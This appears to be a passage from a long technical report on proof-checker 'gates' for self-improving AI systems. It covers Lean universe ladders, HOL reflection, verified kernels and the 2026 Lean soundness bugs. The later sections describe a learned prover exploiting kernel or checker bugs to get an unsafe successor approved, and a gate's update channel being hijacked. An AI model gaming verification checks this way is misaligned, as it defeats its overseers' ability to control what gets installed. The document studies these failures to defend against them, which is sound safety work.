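| The software eventually stops after any request | T is right whenever it proves that a program halts |
| After some version, no later version ever fails | T is sound for claims of this form, which is more than being right about halting |

The last claim is harder because no finite stretch of the system's history has to reveal whether it is true. A long run without failures doesn't prove it, and a failure doesn't rule it out, because the safe period could still start later.

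### A ladder made of universes

Every Lean proof uses finitely many universes, so we can divide Lean's logic into fragments. Let Lean(k) be the fragment whose proofs use only Prop and the k universes from Type 0 to Type k − 1. Lean can prove each fragment consistent.

1. ZFC(k) proves that Lean(k) is consistent, because Carneiro's model needs one inaccessible cardinal for each universe above Prop.
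2. Lean(k + 2) can build Werner's trees for ZFC(k).
3. "Lean(k) is consistent" is a statement about numbers, since a number can code each proof. By the matching of numbers in the trees with Lean's own, Lean(k + 2) also proves it.

So about two extra universes are enough to prove a fragment consistent. The "+ 2" in the second step appears in both recent papers. Bresolin and Mamino encode ZFC(n) using universes up to number n + 2, with Prop as number 0, and Carneiro gives the same count. His formal proof that ZF is consistent also fits this count, since it uses Type 0 and Type 1 for a set theory with no inaccessible cardinals. For the first step, Carneiro warned in *Theory of Lean with n universes* (Rute, 2024), another forum discussion, that his count could be off by one. A step might therefore need one extra universe or three. It needs at least one, because Lean(k), if consistent, doesn't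 prove its own consistency.

Lean can't combine these results into a single theorem that Lean(k) is consistent for every k. That theorem would imply that Lean as a whole is consistent, because any contradiction in Lean would have a finite proof and so would already appear in some Lean(k). Similarly, for checkers with a length limit, T proves each instance but not the general statement.

Neither Werner, Carneiro, nor Bresolin and Mamino discuss self-improving systems. What follows for successors is an inference from their results.

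Suppose a parent's gate accepts proofs in Lean(k + 2), and its proposed successor's gate accepts only proofs in Lean(k). To approve the successor, the parent has to prove that every program Y the successor approves is good. If both gates act only on complete proofs, a calculation can check any chain of approvals that ends in a program turning down the chocolate. Good(Y) therefore means that no such chain starts from Y. If the successor had a proof of Good(Y) and Y were bad, Lean(k) could also prove that the bad chain exists, so Lean(k) would be inconsistent. The parent can prove that Lean(k) is consistent, so it can approve the successor without seeing the proofs the successor will later act on.

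The parent can also trust the successor's proofs that programs stop. Every theorem of Lean(k) is true in Carneiro's model, whose numbers are the ordinary ones. For each claim φ about numbers, Lean(k + 2) therefore proves "if Lean(k) proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the two theories are different.

The successor can in turn approve only systems with fewer universes than its own, so the line of successors eventually ends. A line that starts with 1,000 universes and loses two each time would last about 500 generations. A parent that accepts proofs from all of Lean could approve a first successor limited to any number of universes, but not one that also accepts all of Lean. This is the earlier ladder T, T+1, T+2, with universes in place of the added axioms.

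Losing universes would probably have little effect on a real system. In the 2024 discussion, Rute recalled that no theorem in Mathlib used more than about four levels, and Kevin Buzzard mentioned a count of five. Carneiro thinks even those numbers are too high, because a naive count can go up for trivial reasons. A successor with 50 universes could thus prove almost anything that today's mathematicians have put into Lean. It could also state every claim about numbers and programs that its parent could state, even those its logic was too weak to prove.

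A designer who ran short of universes could fit more generations between two levels by adding axioms. Lean(k + 2) proves that Lean(k) is consistent, and that it stays consistent after adding the axiom "Lean(k) is consistent", then an axiom stating that the enlarged theory is consistent, and so on. A parent with k + 2 universes could approve a successor with 1,000 such axioms on top of Lean(k), and each later generation could drop one. Those axioms would let each generation trust its successor's proofs that something never happens, but not its proofs that a program eventually stops.

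#### Enforcing the limit

A gate needs a precise way to count universes. Carneiro's simplest suggestion is for the kernel to report an error whenever it meets or tries to construct a universe above the limit. In the same discussion, François Dorais worried that the kernel might use high universes that don't appear in the text of the proof, which leaves out much of what happens during checking. Carneiro answered that the count applies to everything the kernel derives while checking. Scanning only the submitted proof for high universe numbers would therefore not be enough.

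Cutting off the top universes also leaves some types without a type of their own, which is awkward for Lean. Carneiro would prefer to keep those universes but restrict what users can build in them. He considers how best to do this an open research question.

Lean's actual kernel can handle only a limited number of universes, because a computer can represent only finitely many universe numbers. Carneiro recalled the limit as around 2²¹, or about two million, which would allow about a million generations at two universes per generation. The limit also means that the kernel checks proofs in a fragment of Lean's full logic. The full logic proves that fragment consistent, but the proof would need slightly more universes than the kernel can handle. If the fragment is consistent, the kernel cannot accept any proof of its consistency.

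#### Which steps a machine has checked

Machines have checked the step from set theory to Lean more thoroughly than the step back. Werner checked his encoding of sets as trees in Coq (now Rocq). Bresolin and Mamino's Lean code covers the matching of numbers, and Carneiro's 2026 formal proof that ZF is consistent is a complete example. The first step of the ladder still depends on a pen-and-paper proof that ZFC(k) proves Lean(k) consistent. Carneiro lists a formal proof that Lean is consistent relative to ZFC with inaccessible cardinals as a goal of the Lean4Lean project, which has so far proved parts of the checker correct.

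A gate couldn't use the ladder until someone completed that work inside Lean. The parent would need a Lean proof that Lean(k) is consistent and a proof that the successor's checker accepts only proofs in Lean(k). The mathematical argument gives good reason to expect the first proof exists, but the gate accepts only a proof it can check.

### Assuming that Lean is consistent

A designer could instead declare Lean's consistency as an axiom. Let C be the statement "no Lean proof of a contradiction exists", written in Lean using a coded definition of a Lean proof. A parent that uses Lean plus C can approve a successor whose gate accepts every Lean proof, with no limit on universes. The argument is the same as before, with C replacing the proof that Lean(k) is consistent.

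Adding the axiom C extends the sequence of generations by only one, at the top. Lean plus C doesn't prove its own consistency, so a parent that uses it can't approve a successor that also uses C.

C also doesn't let the parent trust everything a Lean-based successor might prove. It covers claims that something never happens, but Lean plus C, if consistent, can't prove that every program Lean proves to halt does halt. Suppose it could. If Lean plus C were inconsistent, Lean would disprove C by proving that a search for a contradiction in Lean halts. The search would then halt, contradicting C. Lean plus C could therefore prove its own consistency by this argument, which Gödel's theorem rules out. If a successor relies on proofs that programs eventually halt, the parent would need a stronger axiom to approve it, such as "if Lean proves that a program halts, it halts". Otherwise, the successor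 would have to use deadlines.

People who already believe that Lean's logic is sound take on no new logical risk by adding C, because a sound logic is consistent, so C is true. Consistency alone is not enough, because a consistent but unsound Lean might prove that Lean is inconsistent, and adding C would then produce a contradiction.

The practical danger of adding C is that the coded definition may contain a mistake. Suppose it counts some meaningless string as a proof of a contradiction. C then implies that no such string exists, but Lean can run the definition on the string and prove that one does. Lean plus C would be inconsistent, and a prover that found the string could use it to get any successor past the gate. Without C, the same mistake would only make a theorem about Lean proofs wrong or impossible to prove.

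## Proof assistants that have been verified inside proof assistants

Several groups have used a proof assistant to define what counts as a proof in some logic and to prove theorems about that definition. To trust a checker completely, one would want two such theorems. The first is that the checker's code accepts a proof only if every step follows the logic's rules. The second is that whatever those rules prove is true.

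Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a checker's code. A checker manipulates finite expressions, and T can prove that a program applies T's rules correctly without proving that the rules are sound. The same kind of proof would work for a checker of an inconsistent logic. The theorem does stop a consistent T from proving its own rules sound, so anyone who wants to prove a logic sound has to work in a stronger logic, add an assumption, or prove soundness only for a weakened version of the logic.

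### HOL Light's kernel

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), a theory of types and functions that is much weaker than Lean's logic. Its kernel is about 400 lines of code in the programming language OCaml. Only the kernel can create objects of the type "theorem", so the rest of the system can't produce a false theorem if the kernel is correct. In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, reported verifying a detailed model of this kernel in HOL Light itself. He proved two results:

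- HOL with an extra axiom, called I, proves that ordinary HOL is consistent.
- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs interpret every type as a set. HOL starts with a type of truth values and a type of "individuals", and builds function types from them. The axiom of infinity makes the type of individuals infinite. Without that axiom, one individual is enough, so every type is finite and all the types fit inside one infinite set, which HOL can supply. With the axiom, HOL has an infinite type, a larger type of functions on it, a still larger type above that, and so on. HOL can't prove that any set is big enough to hold them all, but Axiom I asserts that one exists. The assumption is modest, since ZF proves that there is such a set.

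Harrison's consistency proof for HOL without the axiom of infinity is useful even though most mathematics needs infinite sets, because he was mainly worried about bugs in renaming variables. These accounted for almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems, and they lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom. For example, suppose a function ignores its input x, a truth value, and returns a different variable that is also called x and has the unspecified type α. If a user sets α to the type of truth values, the two variables become the same, and the function now returns its input. To prevent this, the kernel has to rename one of them first. The code for this is intricate, and Harrison proved that his model of it is correct.

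The model differs from the real program in several ways. Harrison translated the OCaml functions into logic by hand, replaced exceptions with ordinary return values, and left out a shortcut that compares memory addresses. He didn't cover the rules for defining new constants and types. OCaml also lets a program alter a string after creating it, so the kernel's protection of its types and terms is imperfect. Harrison knew of this weakness, but his model couldn't represent it.

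A bug in HOL Light could in principle have made it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that this proof would trigger a bug nobody had met elsewhere. He added that HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but very different code. For a proof assistant that must accept or reject a learned prover's proofs, exporting them is the better safeguard.

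### A verified kernel that runs

Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens used HOL4, a related proof assistant, to extend Harrison's work to cover definitions, which every real project uses. They represent the current theory as a list of updates, each of which adds a type, constant, axiom or definition. They proved that HOL's inference rules lead only to true conclusions, and that a theory with a model still has one after any permitted definition. The proof doesn't cover new axioms, because a user can add a false one.

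The soundness theorem assumes that some type, μ, behaves like a universe of sets, with pairs, unions and power sets. Under that assumption, anything provable in HOL is true in all models of HOL, according to MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of later research.

The four researchers also produced a verified implementation of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language that has a formal specification and a verified implementation. Myreen and Owens had written a tool that translates functions from HOL into CakeML and proves that each translation computes the same function as the original. The kernel's correctness proof therefore applies to a program that runs, whereas Harrison's applied to a hand-made model of a program. One still has to trust the hardware and the assumption about μ.

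A designer could build a fixed gate on this kernel instead of Lean's. The gate's code would have a correctness proof and would rely on a weaker logic, but it couldn't use Mathlib or accept the Lean proofs that today's language models write.

The soundness proof could also be written in Lean. Lean's logic is stronger than ZF, so it can prove, with no added axiom, that a large enough universe of sets for HOL exists. A parent that accepts Lean proofs could therefore, in principle, approve a successor that acts on any HOL proof. That successor, which relies on a much weaker logic, couldn't approve another HOL-based system in the same way. The relative strength of the two logics implies that the soundness proof is possible in Lean, but somebody would still have to write it.

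### From provable to true

Even soundness in every model doesn't quite give a parent what it needs. Suppose HOL proves φ, the statement "this operating system never overwrites a certain file". The soundness theorem then yields a fact about sets that represent the operating system in a model, but the parent needs φ itself.

In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar closed this gap in HOL4 with *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. They work in a logic they call outer HOL and study a copy of it that they define and call inner HOL. The two must agree on what φ means, including the meaning of every user-defined constant. Their software achieves this in three stages.

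1. **It copies objects into the model.** A function called to_inner sends each object of outer HOL, such as the number 3, to a set in μ that represents it. Which set it uses doesn't matter, as long as different objects get different sets and the representatives of each type themselves form a set. HOL's choice operator picks a suitable function. Each representative carries a label for its type, so that a number and a list can't end up as the same set. Truth values and functions need special treatment, because the semantics of HOL already fixes which sets represent them.
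2. **It proves that meanings match.** Given a formula, the software produces a theorem stating that the formula's meaning in the model equals the copy of its meaning outside. It starts with the smallest parts and works upwards. For "the successor of x", it needs to know that the inner symbol for "successor" stands for the copy of the outer successor function, and that the inner x stands for the copy of x.
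3. **It builds a model in which this is so.** The software replays the outer definitions one by one in inner HOL, and makes each new constant stand for the copy of its outer counterpart. The defining equations hold outside, so they also hold of the copies.

If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model by the soundness theorem, and φ is true outside it because the meanings match. The result is a theorem of outer HOL:

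if μ is an inaccessible cardinal larger than the type of individuals, and inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

The software can produce this theorem for any φ, even a false one, unless φ mentions μ, since μ can't contain a copy of itself. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the condition on μ is an extra assumption that HOL can't prove.

The existence of an inaccessible cardinal is a stronger assumption than HOL needs, as Harrison's axiom I shows, but Fallenstein and Kumar chose it because set theorists have studied it for a long time. They then proved in HOL4 that it implies the axioms about μ that the earlier soundness theorem used. This lowers the risk of a subtly wrong axiom, which a designer would also face in adding "Lean is consistent" to Lean.

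The whole implementation took about 1,800 lines of program code and 1,000 lines of proofs about the models. According to MIRI, the implementation ran into difficulties that hadn't come up in the earlier theoretical work. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one constant apply to many types.

### Why the assumption doesn't carry down

This theorem justifies accepting, in outer HOL, proofs that use only HOL's ordinary axioms. A successor that reasons like its parent would also assume an inaccessible cardinal, and the theorem doesn't cover proofs that use that assumption.

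Fallenstein and Kumar consider moving the assumption into the statement. Let φ be "if μ is inaccessible, then ψ". This φ mentions μ, so the software adds the condition that μ is smaller than itself, which is impossible. They could instead use another type, ν, and let φ be "if ν is inaccessible, then ψ". The software can handle this, but the theorem it produces assumes that both ν and μ are inaccessible and that ν is smaller than μ. So outer HOL has to assume two inaccessible cardinals to justify trusting proofs that assume one, and n + 1 for proofs that assume n.

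Fallenstein and Kumar point to a similar arrangement from 1990 in another proof assistant, Nuprl. Allen, Constable and colleagues gave Nuprl a rule for inferring φ from a proof that φ is provable. Each use of the rule has a numbered level, and that proof may use the rule only at lower levels.

### Spending one cardinal per update

Model polymorphism, the relative of parametric polymorphism mentioned earlier, makes this loss harmless. LCA(0) means that the individuals fit inside μ, and LCA(t + 1) means that μ is inaccessible and has a strictly smaller subset that satisfies LCA(t). So LCA(t) provides t inaccessible cardinals, one inside another.

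Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, along with any updated versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. An operating system with a replaceable gate installs an update v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL of

for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves the matching reflection principle in outer HOL:

if inner HOL proves "for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v)", then for every t, if LCA(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

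The engineers can use this to prove that the first version, v₀, satisfies the condition its own gate imposes. The argument follows the one for Botκ. They verify v₀'s own behaviour directly. Under LCA(t + 1), the reflection principle then implies that every update v₀ installs is safe for t further updates.

Trusting the proof uses up one cardinal, but the new version also has one fewer update to cover, so the two reductions cancel. The engineers get a statement about v₀ in exactly the form the gate requires. A later version with the same kind of gate can therefore pass by the same argument, and the engineers don't have to choose the number of updates in advance.

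The statement about v₀ begins "if LCA(t)", so its users have to believe LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that one can prove in ZFC that this is true in some model, given the much stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists, which set theorists commonly study. In Lean, enough universes would give any single case of LCA(t). But if one type satisfied every case, Lean would be consistent, by the comparison with set theory in the previous section. A Lean version of the scheme would therefore have to add the existence of such a type as an axiom.

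### The agent this was meant for

In its announcement, MIRI said the next goal was to build toy agents inside a HOL proof assistant and have them reason using model polymorphism. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) described their progress in a conference talk, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*.

The agents were to operate in Botworld, a grid-based simulation in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. The task was to create a robot that could rewrite itself into a provably safe robot with the same overall design. "Safe" might mean that some particular robot is never destroyed.

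Each agent has two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester is sophisticated, untrusted code that proposes a command based on the situation, along with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. The verifier, which is simple and trustworthy, checks the proof. It issues the proposed command if the proof is valid and the default if it isn't.

A language model could serve as the suggester without any change to the verifier. The default command gives the agent something to do when no proof arrives, and the suggester only has to prove that its suggestion is no worse than the default. If the default is harmful in some situation, an equally harmful suggestion can therefore pass.

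Two problems had slowed Kumar and Fallenstein down, but by the time of the talk they had formalised Botworld, designed the agent and proved part of the design correct. Their library for model polymorphism was unfinished, and so was Candle, the self-verifying HOL prover that was to serve as the verifier.

- The agent has to run its suggester, which is itself a program that may change. They had spliced the suggester's code into the agent's code. A cleaner design would let the agent run any program it was given, but verified support for that in CakeML was still a research topic.
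- The suggester's proofs need a complete internal copy of Botworld, the agent's goals and the machinery for model polymorphism. The running time of the 2015 software grew faster than the number of definitions. They had begun a second version that took as many definitions as possible as axioms, which is quicker but leaves more to trust.

Kumar estimated that building a self-improving Botworld agent would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. He thought it looked possible but harder than expected. Candle got further, and in 2022 Kumar, Myreen and two colleagues presented it as a verified implementation of HOL Light.

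### Lean's kernel, rewritten in Lean

Lean4Lean, the external checker introduced in the first section, is the closest equivalent to these projects for Lean. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that he could also prove theorems about it there. It closely follows the official C++ kernel, doing the same things in the same order. In an earlier version of the paper, Carneiro timed both on an ordinary laptop processor.

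| Library checked | Official kernel | Lean4Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own package | 37.0 seconds | 44.6 seconds | 1.21 |
| Batteries, an extended standard library | 32.5 seconds | 45.7 seconds | 1.40 |
| Mathlib and everything it uses | 44.5 minutes | 58.8 minutes | 1.32 |

For a gate, a second check is worth an extra third on the checking time. But *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir, describes the code as derived directly from the C++ kernel and likely to share some of its bugs. An operator who wants the two checkers' errors to be unrelated would do better to add one written from scratch. Carneiro sees an advantage in the resemblance, since a proof about Lean4Lean is also evidence about the kernel that everyone uses.

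#### A bug that turned up in a failed proof

Carneiro found one soundness bug in Lean because he could not prove a theorem. For speed, Lean stores a short summary of each expression, including whether it contains variables. The summary has only a few bits for this. When an expression was nested too deeply to fit, Lean reported an error but continued with a summary of zero, which means "no variables".

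The same fault affected expressions for universe numbers. If u is a variable for a universe number, then max(0, u) equals u. Carneiro wrapped u in about 17 million (2²⁴) layers of this operation, and Lean treated the result as if it didn't contain u. The result would then be the same universe for every u, which would make Prop equal to Type 0. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If the natural numbers were a statement in Prop, 0 and 1 would be two proofs of it, so 0 would equal 1.

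Lean's developers fixed the bug after Carneiro reported it, and the program now crashes when the summary overflows. Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch the bug because people don't write expressions 17 million layers deep, but a prover searching for ways to break the kernel might.

Carneiro also noticed that the official kernel adds large numbers with fast built-in arithmetic without checking that addition in the current file has its usual definition, which Lean4Lean does check. Exploiting the gap would require replacing Lean's most basic library, which isn't supported. A gate should therefore supply that library itself and never accept it from the prover.

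#### What Carneiro has verified

In the 2026 version, Carneiro reports proofs for the main body of the checker. These cover the functions that work out an expression's type, simplify an expression, and decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. If the last of these returns "yes", for instance, then Lean's rules really do make the two expressions equal. Several parts are still missing:

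- The proofs don't cover inductive types, which include the natural numbers and nearly every data structure in a program. The checker handles them in practice, but Carneiro hasn't finished stating the rules it should follow.
- They don't cover the function that adds a new definition or theorem to the ones already accepted. Carneiro considers this the most significant gap, because nobody can use a kernel without it.
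- They need some form of the claim that each expression has essentially one type, which has been a conjecture since Carneiro found the error in his thesis.
- They rely on an assumption about the stored summaries that is false in Lean's logic. Carneiro notes that the program can never reach the cases in which it fails, but Lean's logic can't express that.

All of this concerns the code. For the soundness of Lean's rules, there is still only Carneiro's pen-and-paper argument.

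Schemes for replaceable gates, such as Payor's rule, need a definition, written in Lean, of what counts as a Lean proof. Lean4Lean could supply one even in its present state, because it is written in Lean and a designer could define a proof as whatever it accepts. Any bug in Lean4Lean would then become part of the definition, so a successor could satisfy the rule as written with something that isn't a proof.

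### Checkers that might never finish

The division between code and rules does not hold for one question about a checker, whether it always gives an answer. To check a proof in Lean or Rocq, the kernel has to run programs contained in the proof. In this kind of logic, one can usually show consistency by showing that every such program finishes, because a proof of an absurdity would then reduce to a simplest form, and no proof in simplest form ends in an absurdity. So if Rocq could prove that all these programs finish, it would prove its own consistency.

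MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues to verify a checker for Rocq in Rocq. Assuming that Rocq's computations always finish, they have proved that the checker accepts exactly what the rules allow. They have also verified erasure, a step that strips types and proofs from a program before it runs. A gate that installs runnable code would need such a step as well as a checker.

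In 2024 Carneiro noted that MetaRocq assumed the correctness of the part of Rocq that decides whether a recursive definition is acceptable. That part had caused soundness bugs before. MetaRocq also couldn't yet check Rocq's standard library, because it lacked two features of the real system. Like Lean4Lean, it has exposed a bug in the system it models.

Lean4Lean can't use MetaRocq's assumption that simplification always ends, because Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed a Lean expression that simplifies forever. This doesn't make Lean inconsistent, since Carneiro's consistency argument doesn't depend on computations finishing. Lean4Lean stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds, a limit that turned out to be high enough for all of Mathlib. The limit is acceptable for a gate, because the gate rejects a successor when the checker stops with an error.

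### Replacing the checker itself

The proof assistant Milawa lets its users replace the entire checker. It accepts a new checker once it has a proof that the old one could also prove everything the new one can. Wei Dai's rule sets the same condition for a successor. Myreen and Jared Davis have proved Milawa sound down to the machine code that runs it.

A self-improving system could use this mechanism without assuming any large cardinals, but it could never move to a stronger logic. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a version for HOL that would require only that whatever the new checker accepts is true. That version would allow checkers with new axioms, but it would need the large-cardinal assumptions. They leave comparing the two approaches to later work.

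Milawa's condition applies to checkers, but a learned system would mostly replace other parts of itself. Proving those replacements safe requires a definition of safe behaviour, which none of these projects supplies. For this reason, Kumar and Fallenstein said in their talk that proofs about AI systems were premature, apart from work on reflective reasoning such as their own. Their 2015 software accepts any definition of Safe(t, v) that avoids type variables. In the paper's concrete example, Safe(t, v) means that the number v is not equal to t + 1.

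## Failures observed in working proof checkers

In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed five soundness bugs in the kernel or in code closely tied to it. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false, such as the claim that a harmful successor is safe. A false proof that used one of these bugs also passed an external checker, which is meant to catch such errors.

### A bug that exporting the proof removes

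Patrick Hulin found one of the five bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean 4.32.1, dated 22 July, fixed it. According to its release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. Metaprograms, such as the tactics Lean users work with every day, are programs in a Lean file that run while Lean processes the file. The malicious metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where such a program already has cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted.

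The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's documentation recommends for untrusted proofs. Comparator checks an exported copy of the proof, which is plain data, separately from the programs that produced it. A gate needs at least this much separation, because a learned prover that submits Lean files is submitting programs as well as proofs, and the gate shouldn't run those programs alongside its kernel.

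### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. After nearly a century, nobody has proved it or found a counterexample.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

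The forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes long extracts from the Lean developers' account of what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. Version 4.32.2, which contains the fix, is also dated 28 July.

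The error was that the kernel left one part of some nested inductive types unchecked. These are data types defined using other data types, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list. Lean's elaborator does check that part, so ordinary users would not have run into the problem, but a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel. The developers classify this as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

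Comparator didn't help this time. The fault was in the definition itself, so the exported copy contained it too, and the kernel made the same error when checking that copy. The Lean (2026) release notes for 4.32.2 confirm that the bug "can be exploited even when using comparator."

Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the disproof lacked an unrelated check, and the disproof exploited both gaps. Jeremy Chen had already reported the gap in nanoda, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version would have caught the false proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found in the same month because models strong enough to find them had become available.

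Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the kernel's. Carneiro has proved part of Lean4Lean correct, but not that code. Completing the proof would probably have exposed the missing check, because a checker that skips one of Lean's rules can't be proved to follow them all.

Kumar's theorem was a supposed disproof of a famous conjecture, so people had an obvious reason to distrust it. Experts examined it immediately and still needed three days to find the fault. A theorem stating that new pump software stays below its pressure limit would attract no such scrutiny. If a prover had used the same bug to "prove" that, the result would have looked just like the true theorems the gate had accepted before.

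### More kernel bugs in August

The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list 12 changes under kernel soundness and related improvements. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one fixes a possible soundness bug. Most of the others add checks as a precaution. Two of the five bugs could let a false proof past comparator: the one behind the Collatz disproof, and another in how the kernel recognises that a universe may turn out to be Prop. According to the notes, also using an external checker such as nanoda protects against bugs of this kind.

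Later in August, a release candidate for the next version made the kernel stricter about inductive types. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), certain irregular definitions could previously go undetected in places the kernel didn't fully check. The kernel now rejects them.

### Errors outside the kernel

The security firm Trail of Bits found a different kind of error while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6. Lean gives each function a logical definition, which proofs use, and compiles it to machine code, which the computer runs. For one text-handling function, the two gave different results on an extreme input. A Lean user can choose to let a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so this mismatch was enough to produce a contradiction. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* used the contradiction to "prove"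 Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory error in the function about three hours after the report, and a contributor removed the remaining disagreement within five days. The kernel worked correctly throughout. Proofs that rely on compiled code depend on an extra axiom, and Lean's command for listing axioms showed that axiom for this proof. A gate that accepts only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

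Such a gate could check every proof correctly and still install a program with a security hole. *who watches the watchers*, a blog post of April 2026, describes two bugs that affected lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. The other let an attacker make the program unavailable. The proofs covered neither the runtime nor this kind of attack.

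### Repairing a fixed gate

None of these failures involved Löb's theorem. Each was a programming error or a gap in a specification, and people could repair it without adding an axiom or moving to a stronger theory.

A fixed gate built on 21 July 2026 would still contain all five bugs, so the operators need a way to update the gate that the system it controls can't use. After each update they should also recheck every earlier proof, because an unsafe version may have used the bug to get approved. Rechecking would identify that version but couldn't undo what it had done. The earlier argument that a fixed gate is safe assumed that each version leaves the gate alone, which is no longer guaranteed after one false approval.

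The developers produced the July fix within an hour, but an operator who installs every such fix automatically lets new code into the gate without a proof. Anyone who can publish or tamper with an update could then take over the gate without finding a bug in the kernel.

### Provers that look for bugs

More failures of this kind are likely. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, on the July bug: "This is going to keep happening." His reason was that AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels.

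Kernel bugs have done little harm to mathematicians, who usually want a theorem to be true and have no use for a proof that works only because of a bug. But if training rewards a prover whenever the gate accepts its proof, exploiting a bug earns the same reward as finding a valid argument. The prover may well find an ordinary proof for a safe successor. If Lean's logic is sound and the specification is right, no genuine proof exists for an unsafe successor, so any proof the gate accepts for one must exploit an error. A bug that no mathematician would ever trigger by accident could therefore be responsible for every unsafe successor the gate lets in.

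### The case for several independent checkers

The usual defence is to require several checkers to accept the same proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes the standard argument that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The Collatz case supports this, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each checker and one of those bugs had already been fixed. In the account skybrian quotes, the developers drew the same conclusion and warned that users need current versions of both programs. The organisation behind Lean has promised to invest in more independent checkers.

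A much larger example came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, and worked from an export that contained no runnable code.

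Checking on that scale takes time. A Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), describes a log of the checks that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept. On 22 November, independent checkers had accepted the full export and Lean4Lean had accepted all 175,187 modules of the library, but the official kernel was still checking the full export. An operator could reasonably wait a few days before installing a new version of a system, but the wait would be harder to accept if that version fixed something urgent.

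Capable provers weaken the case for using several checkers, because one proof can exploit different bugs in different checkers. The Lean notes for 4.32.2 make this point and cite Kumar's use of the nanoda bug as a demonstration. The earlier arithmetic for a second checker treated its mistakes as chance events, but a prover that can study both programs can deliberately search for a single false proof that both accept.

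More checkers still help, because one checker without an exploitable bug is enough to stop every false proof. But how much each added checker reduces the risk depends on how much its implementation differs from the others, so the risk doesn't fall by a fixed factor each time.

If one checker accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them may have a bug. A gate that only returns "rejected" and allows another attempt helps the prover learn which tricks work on which checker. It would be safer for the gate to stop accepting submissions until someone has explained the disagreement.

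A checker can fail to approve a proof for a harmless reason. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports results for a proof checker written from scratch in Rust, on a public set of tests called the Lean Kernel Arena. The checker gave no wrong verdicts but reached no verdict on a few tests, including a large library about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. A gate that required kiota's approval would have blocked that library even though it is a valid test case.

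Independent checkers all implement Lean's logic and check the same formal statement, so they can't catch an unsound axiom or a badly written specification. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, which is a stronger guarantee than agreement between unverified programs. Because of Gödel's theorem, though, such a proof in Lean must either add an assumption or cover fewer universes, and users should know which it does.

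### Bugs that nobody has reported

Soundness bug counts are a poor way to rank proof assistants. A commenter in an online discussion started by RebelPotato points out that the number of bugs found depends heavily on how many people use a system and read its code. The commenter found soundness bugs in a couple of major verifiers for Metamath, even though that proof system is designed to be as simple as possible and should be easy to check correctly. The commenter thinks the bugs had survived because so few people had looked.

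A simpler kernel may still help. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle responds to the Collatz case by asking why systems like Lean put so much into the kernel. HOL Light builds its inductive types outside the kernel from simpler rules, so a mistake in that code can make a definition fail but can't create a false theorem. But the post also acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs and that someone might discover a terrible new one tomorrow.

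The burst of fixes in the summer of 2026 could mean that Lean's kernel has few bugs left, or that anyone who looks hard enough will find another. If equally capable models kept searching for months and found nothing new, that would be good evidence against remaining bugs of the kind they can find, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable prover might find.

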